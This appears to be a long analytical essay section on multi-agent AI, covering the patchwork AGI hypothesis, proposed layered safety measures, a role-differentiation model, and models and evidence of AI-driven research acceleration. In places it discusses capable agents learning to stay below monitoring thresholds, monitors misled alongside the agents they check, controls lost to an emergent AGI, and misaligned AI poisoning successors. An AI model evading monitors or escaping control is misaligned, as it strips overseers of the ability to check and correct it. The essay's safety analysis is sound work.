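*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, is the best-known argument against a world of obedient services. It is older than Drexler's report, though Gwern later added a reference to the report. The essay contrasts tools, which only supply information for people to act on, with agents, which act. Gwern thinks competition will favour agents because people slow things down. If a human check takes half the time of every trading decision, better software can at most double the speed of trading.

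Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions absent from those games. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can match any tool and sometimes beat it.

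This is a good argument for agency, but agents need not be general. All four members of the financial team are narrow agents. Gwern's argument therefore weakens Drexler's picture somewhat but has little effect on the patchwork hypothesis. A passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Gwern quotes in a footnote, poses a bigger problem for that hypothesis. Bostrom argues that a modern economy contains too many kinds of task for anyone to write special-purpose software for all of them, and that many of the tasks would change before the work was finished. Software that can learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage.

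Drexler's service for developing services is meant to supply that advantage. He insists that a general capacity to develop AI doesn't give any particular system general capabilities. This may be true of the design, but a customer who can give any new task to one provider and get back a working solution has something very like a general system, however it is divided internally.

### Why the change might go unnoticed

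A company that trains a powerful model can test it to learn roughly what it can do, but a patchwork AGI might have no owner and no release date. Each firm would see its own agent doing its usual job, and the general ability would exist only in the interactions between different firms' agents. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that includes people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks. Without a condition like this, any company whose staff use AI would qualify.

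They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a range of subjects wide enough to count as general. Observers could also track the hardest tasks the best groups can do and how quickly new partnerships produce new kinds of ability. Another sign would be a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information and begin to act as an "intelligence core", especially if they also accumulate resources.

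These signs would be hard to interpret. To establish that no member could do a task alone, someone has to show that a single agent fails at it with the same tools and the same amount of computing, and the firms in an open network have little reason to run that experiment. Dense traffic is also ambiguous, since a busy payroll system would produce it. Trends seem more useful than any single measurement, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend tracking them in case the change has no clear starting point.

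They leave open how quickly a patchwork AGI would emerge. Skills might accumulate slowly as more agents join. High costs of connecting agents could also delay it, just as firms that adopted electricity and computers had to reorganise before they saw much benefit. But if standards make connection almost free, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. A new orchestrator that was much better at dividing up tasks could also make the whole network more capable at once, using agents already in it.

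### A threshold at which coordination switches on

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, September 2026) uses a mathematical model to describe one mechanism for a sudden change. In the model, agents in a large population meet in pairs and gain by doing different things. At each meeting, an agent chooses to go or to defer. If both go, each loses 1, much as two programmers might ruin each other's work by editing the same file. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the agent that defers gets 2.

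If both agents defer, each has an incentive to switch, because switching alone would raise its payoff from 3 to 6. If nothing distinguishes the agents, the stable solution is for each to choose at random with even odds, which earns an average of 2.5. They would average 4 if they could reliably take opposite roles.

In the model, a kind of reputation serves this purpose. Each agent carries a record of its past choices that fades with time. The record moves one way when the agent goes and the other way when it defers. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of the difference between their records, and the one that appears to have gone more often goes again, which moves its record further in that direction. The agents start out alike except for random noise, so the question is whether small differences die away or grow into lasting roles.

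For a single pair of roles, the answer depends on one number, the loop gain Λ:

Λ = persistence of identity × agents' ability to infer × clarity of signals × strength of the role

Persistence is how strongly each choice marks the record compared with how fast the record fades. Inference is how well an agent turns blurred readings into the right choice. Clarity covers both the noise in those readings and the way the platform pairs agents. The strength of a role is how much difference it makes in a given kind of task. While differences between agents are small, and if noise is ignored, an agent's lean x towards one role changes at the rate γ(Λ − 1)x, where γ is the speed at which records fade and Λ is the gain. The lean dies away if the gain is below 1. If the gain is above 1, the lean grows and the population splits into agents that habitually go and agents that habitually defer.

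Suppose the gain is 0.6 when the platform pairs agents at random. Pairing the highest-ranked agents with the lowest-ranked doubles it to 1.2, and roles appear. Nobody has retrained or replaced an agent, so tests of individual agents would give the same results before and after the change. But for any given level of noise and memory, agents below a minimum ability to infer will never form lasting roles, however well the platform pairs them.

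When many roles are possible, such as planner and executor or coder and reviewer, the strongest appears first and the others follow as the gain rises. If they are equally strong, they all appear together. A quiet period after the first role appears can be misleading. Puelma Touzel compares two populations in which one role appears at a gain of 1 and the rest appear much later in a quick burst, at a gain of 13 in one population and 104 in the other. The spread of the agents' records before any role appears would distinguish the two cases, but it differs by only 7%, so a monitor would need records from a great many agents. The platform's operator holds those records and has little incentive to share them. Making the sequence easier to follow can also make the population less efficient at coordinating, by about 40% in one typical case.

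The result depends on strong assumptions. The tasks must reward agents for differing, the agents must present their records honestly, and the set of roles must be fixed in advance. The mathematics also assumes that the population is very large and that each agent has a new partner at every meeting. Puelma Touzel checked the result with simulations, one with 2,500 simple agents, but not with language models, and warns that language models depart from rational choice in ways that can't be described compactly. Riedl's language-model agents did settle into stable roles, but he had given them personas.

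Puelma Touzel treats the population that has divided into roles as the coordinated collective of the patchwork hypothesis. This seems premature, because the agents have only moved from 2.5 to 4 in a game they could already play and have not solved a new kind of problem. Whether coders and reviewers can together do what neither could alone depends on how good they are at coding and reviewing. The result does support the more modest conclusion that an operator who changes how agents find, rank or pair with one another should test the whole system again, even if every agent in it has already passed.

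### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues call their approach distributional safety, meaning safety work on the interactions among agents as well as on each agent. They propose four layers of measures, reasoning that no single measure will be enough but that several might be if they fail for different reasons.

Market design is the layer they develop most. It uses the market's rules to steer what agents do collectively. The market would be at least partly closed off from the open internet and from real financial systems, and every agent in it would have a known legal owner. Agents would also pay for the harm they cause others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so its fee would rise with the redundancy of its additions. Automatic halts would stop chain reactions such as the two booksellers'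 runaway prices.

The second layer, agent safety, sets a minimum standard for taking part. Each agent should be aligned, hard for other agents to manipulate, and easy to stop. Stopping an agent is harder in a group because it may already have passed part of its task to other agents, and the instruction to stop has to reach them too.

Monitoring is meant to catch what the rules and entry tests miss, including early signs of a patchwork AGI. Tomašev and colleagues want some warning thresholds to stay hidden and keep changing, since capable agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Regulation, the outermost layer, adds authority from outside the market through legal liability, insurance, common standards and international agreements. They have some hope that liability is workable, because company law can hold a firm responsible as a unit when no single employee is fully to blame.

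Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so agents that skip them may win more business. A completely sealed market would be safer but would have little value, because agents create value by affecting the world outside. Whoever runs the central controls could misuse them or lose them, possibly to the patchwork AGI itself.

The remedy is also poorly suited to the scenario they think most needs attention, in which general ability appears spontaneously among agents that many firms have released. Market rules bind only those who trade in the market, and no one is in a position to set them for an unplanned network on the open internet. The proposal looks most practical for one company's own agents or for a large platform with a single operator. Elsewhere, regulators would first have to push agents into governed markets, so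 the proposal would depend mostly on regulation, which is likely to be the slowest of the four layers.

Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in having many agents, because overseers can record and regulate messages between agents, whereas the reasoning inside one large model is opaque. This helps to the extent that the important reasoning passes between agents, and less of it will as each agent becomes able to do more alone.

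### The premise in 2026

Drexler wrote in 2019 that "Generality is a challenge, not a default", a claim that has aged badly. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum more than four years later, objects that his report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Readers could easily conclude from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler granted that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated, but thought his abstract model still fitted quite well.

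Both judgements can be right. Companies sell AI as many separate services, much as Drexler described. But a translation service and a contract-reading service may now run on the same model with different instructions, so the variety of services is no longer evidence that the models behind them have limited abilities.

The patchwork hypothesis has the same problem. Its three-hour figure is out of date. As of December 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One model can search for filings, read them, run the analysis and write the report. Large collectives are also often copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this and count it as an advantage, since copies should be less likely to pursue conflicting goals. But this fits poorly with the rest of their argument, because copies can divide up the work and check one another,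 but none of them has a basic skill that the others lack.

The weakest part of the hypothesis is the claim that a network would get there first. Single models are becoming general so quickly that one may reach general intelligence before a network of narrow specialists does.

As models improve, differences in access last longer than differences in skill. A hospital's agent can read the hospital's contracts, and a supplier's agent can read the supplier's costs. Even if both run on the same model, improving that model won't give either agent access to the other's documents. A network of equally able agents can therefore do things that no member can do alone, because its members have different information and permissions. In Puelma Touzel's model, agents that start out the same can also end up in different roles.

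A weaker form of the cost argument still holds. Cheap specialists could bring general ability to organisations that can't afford the best models, but this affects who has that ability more than where it first appears. If every member of a group is already general, the question becomes whether the group can far exceed its best member when that member has the same tools and budget as the group. Experiments on teams address this question directly, and their results are mixed.

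The safety concern depends least on the premise, because changing how agents connect can alter what they do together whether they are narrow or general. Part of the concern is worse when the agents are copies of the same model. The four layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons, and Tomašev and colleagues expect AI systems to do some of the judging and monitoring. If those systems run on the same model as the agents they check, an argument that misleads an agent may well mislead its monitor too.

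## The view that many AI researchers working at once could set off an intelligence explosion

The patchwork hypothesis needs agents with different skills, but a more direct route to an intelligence explosion works even if every agent is a copy of the same model. A company with an AI that can do AI research can run a great many copies of it at once. If the copies find better software, the same chips can run more copies, which can look for further improvements. This process resembles Good's self-improving machine, except that many copies make the improvements instead of a single machine.

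The number of AI researchers could be large because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. According to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a detailed case for this view from the research organisation Forethought, a company with enough chips to train a leading model at that time could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Within a few years, the number of copies would be many millions. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide research AI software, most of them not on the most advanced systems.

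Each copy of an AI may do less work than one human researcher, though. Forethought allows that the first AI able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought expects this gap to shrink quickly as the software becomes more efficient.

### Speed, number and quality

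Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a system could far surpass human thinkers. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually build the other two.

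An intelligence explosion driven by numbers would start with the collective intelligence of many AIs working together and might then produce individual AIs that think better. A developer can use more efficient software to run more agents or, within limits, to run each one faster. More efficient training can also produce a larger and more capable model on the same chips. Forethought's model measures all these gains on one scale, counting an improvement in ability as a doubling if it adds as much "cognitive output" as doubling the number of copies would.

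That makes the mathematics manageable but assumes that having more researchers can make up for having less capable ones. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed, which might never reach a human insight, suggests that this may not always be true.

### The growth model

Forethought begins with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so each doubling takes longer even though the workforce keeps growing.

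If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, by which point progress in the model becomes infinite. As in Yudkowsky's series of doublings, progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before.

Economists use a more general version. Let A be the level of the software and L the amount of research effort. Then

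growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant and the growth rate is proportional, such as 10% a month. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

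growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is less than 1, growth slows.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2. When the software doubles, the doubled workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, and the greater difficulty multiplies it by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. Growth is therefore about 7% faster, and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took a month and no physical limit intervened, infinitely many doublings would fit into about fifteen months.

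With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8. The doubled workforce multiplies the growth rate by only 1.32, and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last, so the total time grows without limit. Even so, if the first doubling takes a month, the software becomes about 500 times better in the first year, doubling nine times compared with 23 in the accelerating case.

So r indicates whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. Forethought's own examples ignore duplicated effort (λ = 1), so progress in them speeds up or slows down more sharply. If the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days at r = 3. At r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which still makes the software about thirty times better in a bit under a year.

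### Estimates of r

One advantage of the model is that r can be estimated from research done by people. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of improving it, so r equals the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the effort. For algorithms in general, Forethought divides a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of 4. It advises particular caution about this figure.

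Most of its other estimates come from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Amount of data that reinforcement learning needs | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under simple constraints) | 1.1 |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition, where its estimates of r range from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data do not rule out a slowdown even there. The estimate measures research effort by the number of researchers and concerns the compute needed to train a model, though the feedback loop depends more directly on the compute needed to run one. Forethought reports that preliminary work by Epoch suggests that r is at least as high for language models.

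It then raises its estimate to between 1 and 4, because better prompting, fine-tuning and harnesses add to the gains from better training, perhaps by up to a factor of two, and entirely new abilities might add as much again. These adjustments push most of the range above the threshold, but they are much less certain than the data they correct.

r also cannot stay high for ever. A given set of chips can presumably support only so much intelligence, and at that limit r would be zero. Forethought sees no reason to think that the limit lies just above human ability, since people were merely the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. An explosion might therefore cover a lot of ground before it stopped.

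### Limits from computing power and training time

Past researchers had more and more chips for testing their ideas. If the growing supply of chips caused much of their progress, estimates of r from that period are too high for a scenario where only the number of AI researchers grows.

A formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a sense of how much this could matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to model software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Suppose that labour and computing power for research used to grow at the same rate and together produced an r of 1.4. If computing power is then fixed, only the labour exponent counts, and r falls to 0.55 × 1.4, or 0.77, so progress slows down instead of exploding.

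Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a future method could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. If the compute needed for each experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run each AI researcher, the fixed stock of chips no longer lowers r, which goes back to 1.4.

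AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before running them and stop each run once the answer was clear. They could learn from small runs too, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. These are good replies, but some ideas may show their value only at full size. Forethought itself suggests that earlier researchers may have picked the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware, and a fixed stock of chips would offer no new scales. It lowers its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both outcomes.

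Training time is a separate obstacle because a new model can take months to train, however many agents are waiting to use it. Forethought proposes using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes thirty times more efficient, a developer could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it larger. Repeating this often enough could shrink training time from two months towards zero. Agents could also improve prompts and harnesses without training a new model.

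This seems right about the direction, but using part of each gain to shorten training runs leaves less for improving models, so the loop would run more slowly than the simple equation predicts. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. It considers an explosion reasonably likely even with a fixed supply of chips, but isn't confident either way. It adds that companies will keep buying chips, which makes some kind of explosion more likely.

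### Faster progress at Anthropic

Until 2026, the argument lacked measurements from inside AI companies. The most important source of these is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

The public estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate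 falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. There are also rival explanations.

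In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to explain it. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. On this account, progress was roughly linear before and after each break, which looks more like a one-time increase in pace than a feedback loop that keeps accelerating.

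Tadepalli accepts that AI sped up Anthropic's researchers but thinks the company would then have had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. When he counts this extra computing power separately, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. In the formula he uses, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both labour and computing power makes it ten times as fast.

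Even a modest acceleration in overall AI progress could imply a very large increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so doubling the pace of overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If discovering methods depends equally on labour and experiments, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Improvements have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic employees informally reported a gain of about twelve times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

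Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She compares the gain to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She warns against picturing each researcher as a team of ten, because ten people do not get ten times as much done, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same gain by hiring any number of people. In Bostrom's terms, this gain is closer to speed than to number.

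The assessment is therefore relevant to the feedback claim, but it doesn't show how much the number of agents matters. Anthropic's researchers got better models, faster work and more agents over the same period, and an index of test scores can't separate their effects. A company could isolate the effect of the number of agents by giving similar research teams the same model and different numbers of agents, then comparing how quickly they made progress.

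A doubled pace also does not establish that r exceeds 1. One large improvement in research tools could raise the pace once without raising it further. The feedback claim requires the pace to keep rising because of the improvements that the research itself produces. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent this, but he also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

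### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity, a related measure, can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

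Part of the contrast comes from a slow start. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. The sample of code is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

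In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of human research and a backlog of unused computing power took effect together. If so, the loss would have dropped sharply even without AI systems doing research. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

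Loss measures the result of research but doesn't show who or what did the research, or how many agents were involved. It is therefore weaker evidence for the feedback claim than METR's work at Anthropic. Loss also doesn't reflect improvements that come later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

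### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, responded to METR's assessment by moving its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. This is roughly the result if AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 times that rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%.

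They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

This is based on several calculations. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the judgement used to choose experiments, puts the threshold in July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028, and extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, and later dates when the runs must also match a smaller effect of 1.2 in May.

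The methods agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as their biggest single source, so if the blogger's or Tadepalli's explanation of the Anthropic data is right, several of the dates would change together.

A forecast can't isolate the effect of the number of agents either, and the forecasters make little attempt to do so here. A company could reach the threshold with a few brilliant AI researchers or a vast number of competent ones. The trend in research taste concerns quality, so the forecasters seem to expect the quality of AI researchers to matter at least as much as their number.

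### Less time and less understanding

An intelligence explosion would affect safety mainly by giving people less time to find and correct mistakes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives an idea of how long outside checks take. It assessed models from 15 July and came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

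Suppose the software had started doubling in mid-July and the first doubling had taken one month. By the time the review appeared, the software would have been about 18 times better in the accelerating case worked out above, where r is 1.2, and about 11 times better in the slowing case, where r is 0.8. The review would have been badly out of date in either case. Over a few months, the initial pace matters more for safety than whether r is slightly above or below 1, so even someone who expects progress to slow down has reason to worry about the initial pace. At Forethought's r of 3, with no duplicated effort, the explosion would have ended in less than three months, before the review appeared.

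People would also find it hard to understand how their AI systems had come about. If 300,000 agents each produce ten words a second, together they produce three million words a second. A thousand human reviewers reading at 250 words a minute could read only about one word in 700. The reviewers would have to rely on summaries by other AI systems, which might share the faults of the agents they were summarising.

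A fault could then pass from one generation to the next. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to improve itself would leave people in an extremely bad position. Forethought warns that misaligned AI could "poison" the development of its successors. These dangers don't depend on the group behaving differently from its members, because every copy of a model would share its faults. However, the research does become harder to follow as the number of agents grows.

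The same workforce could also do safety research, so faster progress is dangerous mainly if checking models speeds up less than designing them. That is a real possibility, because a developer can often tell at once that a new model scores higher but may need much longer to learn whether it can be trusted.

Forethought proposes that companies agree in advance not to exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent rate of software progress, unless they have strong security, methods for containing and monitoring their AI, and outside approval for the most important decisions. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

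OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and agreed that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. But he pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have missed the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, and it would not restrict how many copies of a model a company could use to develop the next one.

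## The view that adding agents brings speed but not an explosion

The growth model behind the case for an explosion allows for some wasted effort, but it sets no upper limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Doubling their number speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are ten of them or ten billion. With the exponent λ at 0.6, as in the accelerating example above, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a year's advance takes about two hours. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls this kind of extrapolation implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The paper is about parallelizability, which is how far work can be split among workers who act at the same time.

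Writers who doubt that large numbers of agents will cause an explosion mostly agree that such groups are useful and that AI is speeding up research. They disagree about how much is left to gain once a group is large.

### Work that has to wait its turn

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the simplest limit in 1967. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 5 of those hours consist of steps that each depend on the one before. Ten thousand agents can share the other 95 hours and finish them in 34 seconds, but the 5 hours remain. The group therefore finishes about 20 times as fast as one agent, and no larger group can do better. If a fraction s of the work is sequential, n agents speed it up by a factor of

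1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

which never exceeds 1/s. In this example, 20 agents already finish about 10 times as fast as one agent and 100 agents about 17 times as fast. The last 9,900 agents add very little.

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the same formula to science. If AI did 40% of the work 90 times as fast, research as a whole would go only about 65% faster, because the other 60% would take as long as before. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks stay the same. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones treats bottlenecks more formally. In his model, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

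*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which holds that people with more processors can take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Ten thousand agents could work on a thousand research projects at once. But this helps only if the projects don't need one another's results. If the idea for one project would occur only to someone who had seen an earlier project succeed, the two have to run in order.

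The paper also cites Brooks's law, which it uses to argue that communication overhead grows with the square of a team's size. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 10,000 agents form almost 50 million. If the workers report only to an orchestrator, most of these pairs don't need to communicate, but the orchestrator then has to read 10,000 reports.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

Some work involves no waiting. An orchestrator could ask 10,000 agents to estimate how much computing power a new training method would save, and average their answers. If their errors were independent and of similar size, the average would typically be 100 times as accurate as a single estimate.

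Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1. This is what would happen if a tenth of the variance, the average squared error, came from something they all shared, such as a false belief from their training data. Averaging cancels the private mistakes but leaves the shared one. If ρ is the correlation, n answers are worth

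n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 10,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about 10. A million agents would also be worth about 10. Reducing the correlation to 0.01 would make the original 10,000 worth about 99, so past a certain point a developer gains far more from making agents different than from making more of them.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, but the problem is real. Trammell notes that the biases of today's models are highly correlated across copies. He suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

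However, averaging is a poor model of some kinds of research. When a computer can check each answer, as with a formal proof, one correct answer among 10,000 is enough, so shared errors matter only if they stop every agent from finding it. AI research is only partly like this, because developers can test whether a new method works, but each test takes chips and time.

### A ceiling that can rise

Unlike the fixed sequential share in Amdahl's formula, the limit Trammell describes can change. He gives the example of a robot factory where engineers want to produce each robot more quickly or cheaply. However many of today's engineers work on this, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. But with an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once.

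Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", meaning anything that helps researchers divide work, do the parts simultaneously, coordinate them and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams are another example. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb.

One limit on AI research is what he calls the serial depth of experiments. A training run is partly a chain of computations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more chains side by side, but shortening a chain takes better technology, such as faster chips. A company also can't skip the chain by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's storage technology,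 a device that held them all would be far wider than the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang.

Coordination is the other difficulty. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results, divide promising directions among themselves and combine their work. Only a limited number can do this usefully at any moment.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept ahead of the supply of researchers, so the ceiling has rarely mattered. This is a problem for Forethought's estimates of r, the ratio that determines whether progress accelerates, because they come from this period. In its estimate for algorithms in general, research effort grew by about 7% a year. Such data can't be used to predict what would happen if effort grew a thousandfold in a year.

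Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the explosion happens as in the standard model.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

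Adding a ceiling to Forethought's growth equation shows how slowly the ceiling must rise to prevent an explosion. In the example with r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings of the software fit into about fifteen months. Suppose that the ceiling already limits research, and that each doubling of the software also doubles the number of AI researchers. If the ceiling doubles too, the total is still fifteen months. If it rises by 87% per doubling, the total becomes about three years. If it rises by 78%, every doubling takes a month, and below that, progress slows down. A ceiling that falls fairly slightly short of doubling is therefore enough to prevent this explosion. With r at 3, an explosion would be much harder to prevent, because growth would keep accelerating if the ceiling rose by just a little more than 26% per doubling.

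The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a related result in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He studies the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, and shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation takes a month to build the next, and the gains are twofold in the first month, fourfold in the second, eightfold in the third and so on. After a year the total gain would be 2^78, or about 300 billion trillion, which is finite but would still alarm people living through it.

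Trammell is often closer to those who expect an explosion than his title suggests. He writes that automating research "will still probably produce a technological explosion", but he argues that the usual evidence for one is incomplete, particularly as a guide to its timing. His ceiling applies to research, not production. Duplicating a discovery adds almost nothing, but a second factory doubles the output of robots, so an economy could grow very fast by building robots that build more robots, even if research had stopped accelerating.

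### Naam's case against agent swarms

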